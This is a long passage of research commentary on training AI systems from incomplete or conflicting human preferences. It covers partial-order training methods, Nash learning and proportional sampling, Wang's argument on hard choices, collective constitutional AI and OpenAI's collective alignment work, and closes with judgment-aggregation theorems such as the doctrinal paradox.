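Yamashita and colleagues first tried a small synthetic task based on FizzBuzz, a programming exercise for beginners. A correct program outputs "Fizz" for multiples of one number, "Buzz" for multiples of another, "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and otherwise the input itself. Each input from 1 to 60 served as a test. The researchers trained five times on each of three pairs of divisors.

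In all fifteen runs, POLPO reached a 0.9 probability of writing a fully correct program, after an average of about 96,000 to 100,000 sampled programs, depending on the pair. Training on the all-pass reward never reached that probability within 512,000 programs. Training on the share of tests passed reached it in seven of fifteen runs.

Training on the share of tests passed can leave a model failing a rare case, as the pair 3 and 11 shows. The only input up to 60 that is a multiple of both is 33, so a program that fails only on 33 still passes 59 of 60 tests, or 98.3%. After 153,600 samples, the models trained on this reward passed 98.07% of tests on average but had only a 0.03% chance of passing the test on 33, compared with 99.28% for POLPO.

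The gains on ordinary coding problems were smaller. The researchers trained language models on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each, and on the introductory part of APPS, a set of competition problems. The table gives the percentage of new problems on which a model's program passed every test.

| Training signal | Qwen3-0.6B, MBPP | Qwen3-4B, MBPP | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, APPS |
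|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30.0 | 62.4 | 20.5 |
| All tests passed | 41.5 | 66.5 | 23.6 |
| Share of tests passed | 42.5 | 66.6 | 23.3 |
| Dominance, one pair at a time | 39.7 | 66.3 | 21.7 |
| POLPO | 44.7 | 67.9 | 25.9 |

The MBPP figures average three training runs, and for the larger model the lead is not much bigger than the variation between runs. The APPS figures come from a single run. Using dominance one pair at a time did worse than either simple reward, so on these tasks the joint loss mattered as much as the incomplete ordering. The joint loss mattered less on IFM5, a test of following up to five instructions at once, where POLPO satisfied every instruction in 61.3% of cases and the pair-by-pair method in 61.0%.

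POLPO learns nothing from a batch in which no answer dominates another. Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and it becomes much more serious when human raters replace the tests.

### What changes with human raters

A program that passes all the tests usually exists, and once the model finds it, the conflict between $y_1$ and $y_2$ no longer matters. However, when raters have opposed values, there may be no answer that satisfies all of them. Tests tend to give the same result each time, whereas a rater may change their mind. Under the intersection rule, one changed label is enough to remove a comparison, so with fifty raters the rule may rank too few pairs to train on.

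In the extreme case of the three raters who never contradict one another, the intersection rule ranks none of their three pairs, so all six complete rankings are linear extensions. Their probabilities add up to 1, so the loss is zero and the model learns nothing from these raters.

A developer might use majority rule instead and count abstentions against a ranking. This puts $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$, and leaves $a$ and $c$ unranked. But the only complete ranking with $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$ also has $a$ above $c$, so the loss is $-\log P(a,b,c)$, the same as if the developer had added that comparison by hand. Training then pushes the model to rank $a$ above $c$, which only rater 1 supports.

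In general, summing over linear extensions fills in every comparison that follows by transitivity. Yamashita and colleagues avoid this by requiring a transitive ordering as input. Dominance always produces one, but majority rule may not. If the majorities form a cycle, no complete ranking fits them, so the total probability is zero and the loss is infinite.

The developer could also skip the group ordering and give each rater a separate loss. Rater 2 would contribute $-\log P(a \text{ before } b)$, rater 3 would contribute $-\log P(b \text{ before } c)$, and neither loss would penalise any position for the third answer. This uses each rater's judgments without inventing any. But the raters still share one set of scores, and scores that put $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$ must also put $a$ above $c$.

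### Adding an "incomparable" label

Preserving a gap in the ordering after training requires more than one score per answer. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that tries to recover several scores from a single kind of question. A person compares two options and reports that the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. The paper models gaps that come from a conflict between objectives and excludes those caused by missing information or carelessness.

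Let $\delta_i$ be the first answer's lead on objective $i$, which is negative if it trails. Let $S$ be the sum of the leads over all the objectives, and let $D$ measure how far they are from being equal:

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_i(\delta_i-\bar\delta)^2}$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average lead. Each label then gets a score:

| Label | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | $S/2$ |
| Second is better | $-S/2$ |
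| Tied | $\alpha$ |
| Incomparable | $\gamma D+\kappa$ |

Each label's probability is $e$ raised to its score, divided by the sum of that quantity over all four labels. The constants $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ set how readily the person reports ties and gaps, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly conflict leads to the "incomparable" label. Drago and colleagues call this the multi-objective Bradley–Terry model. With one objective and no "incomparable" label, it reduces to Davidson's model of ties.

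Suppose the objectives are candour and kindness, with $\alpha=1$, $\kappa=0$ and $\gamma$ about 0.57. The "incomparable" score is then 0.4 times the difference between the two leads. The blunt reply leads the warm one by six points in candour and trails it by six in kindness. Each correction improves the blunt reply by two points on both objectives.

| Comparison | Leads | First better | Tied | Incomparable |
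|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt and warm | 6, −6 | 1% | 2% | 96% |
| Corrected blunt and warm | 8, −4 | 6% | 2% | 92% |
| Twice-corrected blunt and warm | 10, −2 | 31% | 2% | 68% |
| Corrected blunt and original blunt | 2, 2 | 66% | 24% | 9% |

The most likely label is the right one in every row. A tie model with a single score per answer can't do this.

The extra numbers make training harder. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so a learner that keeps moving downhill ends up at the lowest point. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no sensible model of the four labels has a loss that is convex in the leads. A sensible model here is one that makes the right label the most likely when the options are identical, when one option is far better on every objective, and when each option is far better on at least one objective.

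In the example, the loss for an "incomparable" label is not convex. It is about 0.04 when the leads are 6 and −6 or −6 and 6, but 1.74 halfway between, where both leads are zero. A convex loss could be no higher than about 0.04 there. The learner may therefore settle in a poor solution. The paper's bound on the resulting error includes a term that grows with the share of "incomparable" labels and doesn't shrink with more data. For two objectives, the researchers give a procedure that finds the best solution by solving a series of convex problems. For three or more, it is an open question whether an efficient procedure exists.

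With unlimited data, the labels always determine $S$, each answer's total lead, but not everything about the objectives. With two objectives, they also determine the separate scores, except for the scale of the conflict between the objectives and which objective is which. The learner can therefore find two competing values but can't identify which one is kindness.

With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of scores give the same label probabilities, because those probabilities depend only on $S$ and $D$. For example, the probabilities are the same whether the first answer's leads are 2, −1 and −1 or 1, 1 and −2, although it is ahead on one objective in the first case and on two in the second.

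This limits what a developer can do with the learned scores. With two objectives, a policy that is best for some weighting of the learned scores is also best for some weighting of the true ones. With three, that policy may be only approximately undominated unless the weights are close to equal. With more than three, the guarantee holds only when the weights are close to equal. Developers can avoid this problem by asking raters separately which reply is kinder and which is more candid, as Coyne recommends, because the answers supply the missing information.

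The results are theoretical, with a small simulated example, and they concern one person's judgments. If half of a panel firmly prefers the blunt reply and the other half firmly prefers the warm one, nobody uses the "incomparable" label, and a model fitted to the pooled labels will treat the disagreement between the two groups as noise. The developer should fit each rater, or each group of similar raters, separately and then combine the orderings.

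### Why the starting model fills the gaps

A chatbot has to answer the question whatever method the developer uses. If the group's ordering doesn't settle which answer to give, the answer depends largely on the language model as it was before this stage of training. A short calculation shows why.

Take one question, and write $\pi_0(y)$ for the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$ and $q(y)$ for the trained model's. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting maximises

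$$J(q)=\sum_y q(y)\,r(y)-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $q$ from $\pi_0$, which is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. As before, a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Now define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

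$$J(q)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on $q$. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when $q=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Its odds between any two answers are

$$\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi^*(y)}=\frac{\pi_0(x)}{\pi_0(y)}\;e^{\beta(r(x)-r(y))}$$

If the two rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose the starting model is four times as likely to give the warm reply as the blunt one. If the raters leave the pair unranked and the developer gives both replies the same reward, the trained model is still four times as likely to give the warm one, however strong the penalty is. Those odds come from the pretraining text and the sample answers used for fine-tuning, not from the raters.

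This outcome is arguably neutral, since training adds no judgment that the raters didn't make, but it is hard to achieve in practice. A reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score, because it generalises from other comparisons. If the warm reply scores 0.2 higher, the odds in its favour grow by a factor of 2.7 with $\beta=5$ and by a factor of 148 with $\beta=25$. Halpern and colleagues call the general effect preference collapse, in which stronger optimisation concentrates a model on a few high-reward answers even when the reward supports a wider range. A method such as POLPO, which doesn't directly raise or lower an unranked answer's score, can still change that answer's probability, because all answers depend on the same network.

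Even perfect training couldn't preserve the odds for every unranked pair. Suppose the starting model writes the three programs equally often, and training makes $y_1$ nine times as likely as $y_3$. Program $y_2$ was unranked against both, but it can't stay as likely as both. For example, $y_1$ might end up three times as likely as $y_2$, and $y_2$ three times as likely as $y_3$. This is the small-improvement argument in terms of probabilities.

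### Choosing among undominated answers

The developer can still make a defensible choice without a neutral ranking of all three programs. Giving $y_3$ is a mistake when $y_1$ is available, since $y_1$ is better by every test that distinguishes them. No program ranks above $y_1$ or $y_2$. A rule that gives only undominated answers can therefore exclude $y_3$ without implying that $y_2$ is better than $y_3$.

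The rule can still lead to a bad outcome when a model applies it one choice at a time. Suppose a model drafts the corrected blunt reply and then revises it. It may switch to the warm reply, which is unranked against its draft, and then to the original blunt reply, which is unranked against the warm one. The rule permits each switch on its own, but the model ends with a reply worse than its first draft. It can avoid this by keeping a record of the replies it has passed over and never switching to one worse than any of them.

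The rule also doesn't determine how often the model should give each undominated answer. Choosing uniformly at random favors answers that have many near-copies. Keeping the starting model's relative probabilities for these answers avoids that if the model divides a fixed probability among an answer's wordings, but then the choice again depends on pretraining.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) takes three aims from earlier work on systems that serve people with different values. *Overton pluralism* means covering the range of reasonable views, *distributional pluralism* means matching the spread of views in a population, and *steerable pluralism* means letting users or operators adjust which values the system expresses. When two replies are unranked, a system could present both to serve the first aim, sample them in some proportion to serve the second, or let a user or operator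 choose between them to serve the third.

### Sampling in proportion to support

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pursue the second aim in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, starting from a population in which slightly more than half prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. Without a penalty for drifting from its starting point, a model trained on ordinary reward always gives $y_1$, but if a few people change their minds, it always gives $y_2$. Kim and colleagues would prefer the model to give each answer about as often as people rank it first.

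Pairwise comparisons don't reveal exactly how many people rank an answer first, but they do set an upper limit. Anyone who ranks $y$ first prefers it to every other answer, so the share who do can't exceed the smallest share that $y$ wins in any comparison. Kim and colleagues call this limit $u(y)$ and give each answer the probability

$$\pi(y)=\frac{u(y)}{\sum_z u(z)}$$

In the colour example, red wins all comparisons with green and 40% of those with blue, so its limit is 0.4. Blue's limit is 0.6 and green's is 0. The policy gives red 40% of the time and blue 60%, which are the shares of people who like each colour best.

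The method also limits strategic labelling. If a share $w$ of the population ranks an answer first, those people can't raise its probability above $(w+1)/2$ by misreporting. But no rule that gives every such group's favourite a positive probability can also always choose an answer that beats each of the others by a majority. In the colour example, always choosing the majority winner would mean never choosing red, which 40% like best.

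Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred its recommendation to a random film 60% of the time, against 78% for ordinary reward training. But it recommended every film at least 0.49 times as often as people ranked that film first, whereas ordinary training never recommended some people's favourites. The advantage was less clear for a language model with 3 billion parameters. When GPT-4.1 simulated users with different levels of expertise, this minimum ratio was 0.14 for the new method and 0.13 for direct preference optimization.

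The theory assumes that everyone ranks every answer, but we can still apply the formula to the three raters by using coin flips to label the pairs they leave unranked. Answer $a$ then wins at least 2/3 of the labels in each of its comparisons, while $b$ and $c$ each win only 1/6 in their worst comparison. The policy therefore outputs $a$ 2/3 of the time, and $b$ and $c$ 1/6 of the time each.

We would get these probabilities by splitting each rater's third evenly among that rater's undominated answers. Rater 1's share all goes to $a$, rater 2's is split between $a$ and $c$, and rater 3's is split between $a$ and $b$. This is a reasonable way to treat gaps, but the model then gives answer $c$ one time in six, although no rater ranks $c$ above anything. Proportional sampling suits questions of taste better than questions where one answer can be simply worse than another.

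### Nash learning and its guarantee

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which also works from pairwise shares without fitting a score. It treats training as a game between two policies. Each policy writes an answer, and its payoff is the chance that a random rater prefers that answer to the other policy's. The method looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. In the Condorcet cycle, that policy gives each of the three answers a third of the time. If one answer beats every other by a majority, as blue does in the colour example, the policy always gives that answer.

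Halpern and colleagues explain why this policy is attractive when developers can't observe how much raters care. Suppose each rater's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the rater picks $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(r(x)-r(y)))$. A larger $\eta$ means the rater chooses more consistently. Many populations could produce the same shares of labels. For each population, we can compare the highest average reward that any policy could achieve with the average reward that the chosen policy achieves. The chosen policy's distortion is the largest ratio of the first to the second across these populations.

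Gölz and colleagues proved that, for large $\eta$, the distortion of Nash learning is at most about $\eta/2$, and that no method that sees one comparison per rater can guarantee a lower distortion. Ordinary reward training without a penalty has a worst-case distortion of at least about $\eta$. With $\eta=20$, the distortion would be at most roughly 10 for Nash learning, while the worst case for reward training would be roughly 20 or more. With a penalty, Nash learning keeps its guarantee relative to policies that stay equally close to the starting model.

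These are worst cases, but a factor of 10 is still not reassuring. The theorem also puts every rater's rewards on the same scale from 0 to 1, which assumes an answer to how one person's gains compare with another's. It also does not help when the labels for a pair split evenly. Every policy then wins half the time against every other, so the game has no unique solution. If the developer adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the solution is that model.

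### Personal reward models

Freedman's proposal gives each rater a separate reward model. The developer learns a few shared reward functions from many people's comparisons and describes each person by how much weight each function gets. Freedman cites evidence that ten comparisons can be enough to fit a new person's weights. When a user asks a question, the language model writes several candidate answers, a jury of these personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks one. The developer can inspect the votes and change the jury as society's values change. So far Freedman has tested this with simulated raters whose moral outlooks represent different centuries.

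Each juror's score is a weighted sum, so each juror ranks every candidate, and the gaps in a rater's ordering disappear before the vote. A developer could keep the gaps by giving a juror several sets of weights and recording a preference only where all the sets agree.

The system could also skip the vote and follow each user's own reward model. It would then not have to settle disagreements between users, because they would no longer share one answer. This does not help a user who is torn between candour and kindness. Halpern and colleagues also warn that it may narrow what people read and reinforce the views they already hold.

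The next table shows how often a system trained with each method gives the blunt reply on a single pair, assuming the starting model gives the blunt reply 20% of the time and the warm one 80%. Raters who can't rank the pair flip a coin.

| Method | No rater can rank the pair | Half prefer each reply | 60% prefer the blunt reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward training, $\beta=5$ | 20% | 20% | 65% |
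| Nash learning, no penalty | any share | any share | 100% |
| Proportional sampling | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| A personal reward for each user | 20% | mostly, for half of users | mostly, for 60% of users |

Only personal rewards distinguish the first column from the second, because the other methods use pooled shares, which are 50% in both. Only proportional sampling does not depend on the starting model, but it does so by treating raters who can't choose as if half of them supported each reply.

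### Can a system recognise a hard choice?

A system has to recognise an unranked pair before it can hand the pair to the user. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current AI agents can't recognise hard choices, in which neither option is better and the two are not equal. This is also what "unranked" means here.

Wang calls an agent's inability to recognise when options are unranked the Identification Problem. An agent that maximises one weighted sum of its objectives always finds a winner or an exact tie. Listing the undominated options doesn't solve the problem, because options can be undominated and still be ranked overall. Preventing an atrocity and eating a piece of cake are each better on some objective, so neither dominates, yet nobody finds that choice hard. Similarly, neither of two fruit bundles dominates if one has three apples and four oranges and the other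 has one apple and seven oranges, but someone may value them exactly equally.

The criticism applies to POLPO's ordering. It does not rank a program that passes 59 of 60 tests against one that passes only the remaining one, although a programmer would happily take the first. This does little harm in training, where an unranked pair contributes nothing, but it would be a poor rule for deciding when to interrupt a user. The multi-objective Bradley–Terry model handles such cases better, because a large lead on one objective can outweigh a small deficit on another. With the constants used above, a lead of 10 on one objective and a deficit of 0.5 on the other give a 62% chance of a clear preference and a 36% chance of "incomparable".

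A spread-out probability distribution isn't a reliable sign of a hard choice. A model may give two answers 50% each because they are equally good, because it lacks information, or because the values behind them conflict. When a chatbot describes a choice as hard, Wang argues that it is predicting what people say, and that the real trade-off happens earlier, when the developer builds the reward model during training.

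Wang doubts that an "incommensurable" label would solve the problem. Raters would have to distinguish it reliably from uncertainty and indifference, which most people have never been taught to do, and a small panel of experts wouldn't represent the public. Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment gives some reason for optimism, since untrained participants rarely confused "don't know" with "exactly the same". However, the experiment couldn't separate real gaps in participants' preferences from uncertainty about their own tastes.

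### An ensemble that has to be unanimous

Wang tentatively proposes an agent with several reward models, each of which weights the objectives slightly differently. Each set of weights represents one permissible way of making the trade-off, an idea Wang takes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz. The agent prefers an option if every model scores it highest, and treats the choice as hard if different models score different options highest.

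Suppose three models give candour a weight of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and give the remaining weight to kindness. If the blunt reply leads by two points in candour and trails by two in kindness, its weighted leads are −0.4, 0 and 0.4, so the models disagree. If it improves by 0.2 on both values, the leads become −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the models still disagree, as the small-improvement test requires. If it instead leads by 10 points in candour and trails by 0.5 in kindness, all three models score it higher, so the ensemble still ranks the replies when the choice is easy.

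This is the intersection rule again, with reward models as the raters. It works like Sen's range of weights applied to one person's values, so it faces the same objection, that someone has to decide which weights are permissible. With a range from 0.46 to 0.54, for example, the once-improved blunt reply would win outright.

Wang insists that the ensemble's members should represent different permissible trade-offs, not uncertainty about one correct trade-off. If a developer sets the weights deliberately, adding models between the most extreme weightings changes nothing. Reward models trained separately on human labels would also differ by accident, and each extra model would add another chance that an error blocks a preference. The agent would then report hard choices where it only lacked data. Wang has not built such an ensemble and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single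 model.

### Who should resolve it?

Wang's second difficulty, the Resolution Problem, is that an agent that recognises a hard choice still has no good way to settle it. People can settle one by reconsidering what matters to them. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. If the student thinks it over and decides to fight, he has changed his priorities, which a coin toss wouldn't do. Wang argues that current AI agents can't revise their own objectives like this, because people still design the procedures by which the agents learn. The agent must therefore defer to a person, pick arbitrarily, or somehow gain the ability to change its objectives.

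Wang gives three reasons for caution about letting an agent change its objectives. It may end up with objectives people don't share, its decisions become harder to explain, and people may want to reserve some trade-offs for themselves. One reason in favour is that an agent that randomises instead is harder to hold responsible for its choice, though this matters only if AI agents can be responsible for anything. Wang leaves the question open. For a system trained on raters' judgments, the case against letting the agent change its objectives seems stronger to me, at least where the raters have authority in Coyne's sense.

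Deferring to the user is impractical when choices come quickly. A self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would be useless and dangerous. A chatbot usually has time to ask, but a user who wants help with a presentation doesn't want a question about every choice of tone. Wang notes that picking arbitrarily is fine when choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona but seems wrong for Sartre's student. By that standard, it is acceptable to let the starting model's habits determine whether a reply is blunt or warm, but they are a poor way to advise someone who is deciding whether to give up political freedom for material security. In that case, the chatbot can set out both sides and leave the decision to the user.

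Deferring to the user works in that case because the user bears most of the consequences. But if a representative panel has left a pair unranked on a question that affects other people, such as how much detail to give about a neighbour's private life, the user has no better claim than the developer to settle it.

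## What do these results imply for a constitution written by many people?

Even when raters can't agree on how much each chatbot answer should reveal about a neighbour's private life, they may still agree on relevant written principles. In constitutional AI, a language model labels pairs of answers according to such principles. Halpern and colleagues point out that someone still has to use discretion when the principles conflict.

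People can contribute to a constitution by voting on proposed statements, by saying which principle should prevail in a conflict, or by judging cases from which the developer infers a principle. Anthropic has collected votes on statements, and OpenAI has collected judgments of cases. Neither exercise asked people to prioritize some principles over others.

### Collecting votes on statements

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. The raters were 1,002 US adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and geography. The researchers screened out people who had never come across generative AI, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data.

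Raters used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. They could choose "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure". The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, and each rater had to cast 30 votes, or vote on everything available, before adding a statement. The raters contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper's average of 34 is the number of votes per submitted statement.) Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution can't fulfil, such as reporting crimes, which left 275 statements.

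Unlike the video-clip database of Christiano and colleagues, this format distinguishes between statements that a rater considered but passed on and statements that the rater never saw. But a rater may choose "Pass / Unsure" because they are torn, don't understand the statement or don't care, and the format doesn't record which.

### Scoring agreement across groups

The researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort raters into opinion groups by how they voted. It found two, with roughly two thirds of the raters in one and a third in the other. Each statement $s$ then received a score called group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated chances that a random member of each group $g$ agrees with it:

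$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

The scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. Each score is the product of the two groups' estimated support, and neither factor can exceed 1, so every statement they kept had estimated support of at least 72% in both groups.

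*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, in which principles chosen by most participants govern everyone. The objection holds for minorities that the clustering doesn't detect, but the score protects the smaller of the two groups. If 98% of the larger group and 71% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 89% of all raters support it, but it scores only 0.70 and fails. A statement with 86% support in each group scores 0.74 and passes. But if 5% of each group object to a statement and everyone else agrees, the statement scores 0.90, however serious the objections are.

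Since the formula counts only agreement, a pass lowers a statement's score as much as a vote against it. The researchers treated passes differently when they measured polarisation. They started with one minus the gap between the shares of "agree" and "disagree" votes, so a statement on which everyone passed would count as maximally divisive. They then multiplied this by the share of votes that weren't passes, which reduces that statement's polarisation to zero. Median polarisation was low on both measures, at 0.25 without the adjustment and 0.23 with it.

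The score also violates independence, because the groups depend on how people vote on other statements. Suppose 80 out of 100 raters agree with a statement. If there are two groups of 50, each with 40 supporters, the statement scores 0.64. If votes on other statements put the 20 remaining raters in a group of their own, the statement scores zero. The number of groups also affects the score. With 90% support in every group, a statement scores 0.81 if there are two groups and 0.66 if there are four.

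### What sparse votes can guarantee

On average, each rater voted on at most 14% of the 275 statements, so each statement received about 139 votes. Even if all 139 were in favour, they wouldn't prove that most of the 1,002 raters agreed. Any useful guarantee of majority support therefore requires assuming that the people who voted on a statement were a random sample of all the raters.

Under that assumption, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the sample can stray from the truth. With $m$ statements and $n$ votes on each, all the estimated levels of support are within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

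$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For 275 statements, a margin of ten percentage points and 95% confidence, this requires 465 votes per statement. With 139 votes, the guaranteed margin is about 18 points. The required number of votes grows slowly with the number of statements, so ten times as many statements would raise it only to about 580. It doesn't depend on population size, so sparse voting can work for a whole country if each statement gets enough votes.

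This bound covers the worst case for every statement at once. For a single statement with 85% support in each group, the margin of error on its consensus score is about ±0.1 by a rough calculation. That statement scores 0.72, near the cut-off, so sampling error could easily move it below the median of 0.70. The votes can therefore separate popular statements from unpopular ones, but not reliably the last statement included from the first one left out.

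The sample wasn't fully random either, because people could only vote on statements submitted before they arrived. There is also very little information about combinations of statements. If each person voted on a random 14% of the statements, only about 19 people voted on any given pair. Four principles can each have 72% support without any rater accepting all four, because the 28% who reject each one can together include everyone. So even if all 95 ideas in a constitution are popular, there may be nobody who accepts all of them.

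### What the public constitution changed

Three researchers merged similar statements by hand, so that an idea wouldn't gain weight just because several people had submitted it. They then reworded the results as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described behaviour to encourage.

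Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The public and standard models scored about the same on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. When people compared the models in conversation, there was no significant difference in helpfulness, but the standard model had a barely significant advantage in harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

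When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model declined to answer. But on political surveys, the public model's answers were two or three percentage points less similar to those of every US political group than the standard model's were. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. If the public asks for an impartial chatbot, the chatbot's answers may therefore resemble the public's own opinions less.

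Since the constitution was the only difference between the models, it probably caused these effects. But the tests didn't measure whether the model followed any particular principle. *C3AI* (2025) notes this gap in research on constitutional AI generally. So we don't know whether each vote had the effect the rater wanted.

### Collecting verdicts on cases

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, to judge answers to prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. Each rater reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four answers to each, and explained the ranking. Raters also scored criteria that OpenAI had written and added their own. Ranking four answers puts all six pairs in order, even if the rater can't really compare some of them.

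OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave, by prompting a model, GPT-5 Thinking, to rank the same answers according to the Spec. The raters agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation.

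OpenAI then looked for changes to the Spec that would narrow the largest gaps. In one procedure, a reasoning model proposed changes and tested whether they increased agreement with the raters' rankings. In another, a researcher proposed changes, and a model checked whether the raters' written reasons supported them. The researcher caught preferences that the automated procedure missed, such as how raters wanted the model to respond to an indirect hint of suicidal intent. OpenAI staff adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest, without asking the raters to approve the final wording.

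The exercise concentrated on preferences that raters shared and left their disagreements for later research. It therefore has no explicit rule for combining opposed views, and internal reviewers made the final decisions. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* still lists collective alignment among the company's public feedback mechanisms. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026, it invited the public to say where they disagreed with the balance the Spec strikes. This can bring in useful objections, but the people who respond aren't a representative sample.

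### Accepting the reasons and rejecting the verdict

Votes on principles and verdicts on cases can point in opposite directions even when every rater is consistent. Suppose a user asks about a neighbour, and three raters consider these propositions:

- **Breach:** this answer breaches privacy.
- **Rule:** if this answer breaches privacy, the model must refuse to give it.
- **Refuse:** the model must refuse to give this answer.

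| | Breach | Rule | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Rater 2 | yes | no | no |
| Rater 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Rater 2 thinks some breaches are acceptable, and rater 3 doesn't think this is a breach. Each rater's position is coherent, but a majority accepts each premise while a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox. In their standard example, most judges find that a contract was valid and most find that the defendant broke it, but most also find the defendant not liable.

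A developer who collects votes on statements, as Anthropic did, would put the rule in the constitution, and a model that recognised the breach would refuse. If the developer instead collected verdicts on cases, as OpenAI did, it would find that most raters want the model to answer. If the Spec already contained the rule, this would look like a gap between the Spec and the public. Deleting the rule would close the gap, but two of the three raters support it. This could explain some of the 20% disagreement that OpenAI found, though we can't tell how much from its figures.

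Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem if the rule must meet three conditions. It must accept any complete and consistent set of judgments from each rater, treat all raters alike, and decide every proposition in the same way from the pattern of votes on it. When propositions are logically linked like these, no such rule always returns judgments that are both complete and consistent.

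The table contains a short proof for three raters. We count the negation of each proposition as a proposition too. We read the rule as a plain "if-then" statement, which is false only if the answer is a breach and the model need not refuse. Since the voting rule treats all raters alike and all propositions alike, whether a proposition is accepted depends only on how many raters support it.

Suppose two supporters are enough for the group to accept a proposition. The group then accepts "breach" and "rule", so it must also accept "refuse", which has only one supporter. One supporter is therefore enough. But whenever raters split on a proposition, it and its negation each have at least one supporter, so the group accepts both, which is a contradiction.

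Now suppose two supporters aren't enough. The group can't accept "breach", "rule" or "don't refuse", because each has only two. If its judgments must be complete, it has to accept the opposite of each. But rejecting the rule implies that the answer is a breach, which the group has denied.

### Letting the group withhold judgment

Only the second half of that proof uses completeness. Gärdenfors, in *A representation theorem for voting with logical consequences*, calls completeness "a strong and unnatural assumption", since a group in which nobody has an opinion has no reason to accept either a proposition or its negation. But the first half still applies to a group that may withhold judgment. One or two supporters can't be enough, so the group can accept a proposition only when all three support it, and in the example it accepts nothing.

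Gärdenfors proves that this happens more generally, even if the raters may abstain too. The proof covers rules under which the group is consistent, accepts whatever follows from what it accepts, and accepts whatever every rater accepts. The group's verdict on a proposition may depend only on who accepts it and who accepts its negation. Any such rule is oligarchic, meaning that there is a smallest set of raters whose joint acceptance of a proposition is always enough for the group to accept it. If the rule treats raters alike, this set contains everyone.

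The main step resembles the argument for rankings. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are sets of raters, and the group must accept any proposition that all of $A$ or all of $B$ accepts. Suppose also that every rater who belongs to both sets accepts a proposition $x$. Let the raters only in $A$ accept an unrelated proposition $y$, and let those only in $B$ reject it. Then all of $A$ accepts "$x$ or $y$", and all of $B$ accepts "$x$ or not $y$". The group must accept both statements, which together imply $x$. So acceptance by the raters who belong to both sets is enough on its own.

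This argument needs an unrelated proposition for every $x$, so it requires infinitely many propositions. Gärdenfors defends this requirement as an idealisation of a society's freedom to introduce new arguments. Under the theorem, the group can also accept some propositions on which the oligarchs don't all agree.

Dietrich and List (2006), in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, remove both qualifications. They prove that, for many finite sets of propositions, including the three in the example, a systematic rule must accept exactly what all its oligarchs accept if it adopts any set of judgments that all raters share and accepts every logical consequence of its own judgments. If the rule must decide each proposition separately but need not treat them all alike, the theorem requires more logical links between the propositions. Rankings have those links, so the result also covers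 them, much as Weymark's oligarchy theorem does.

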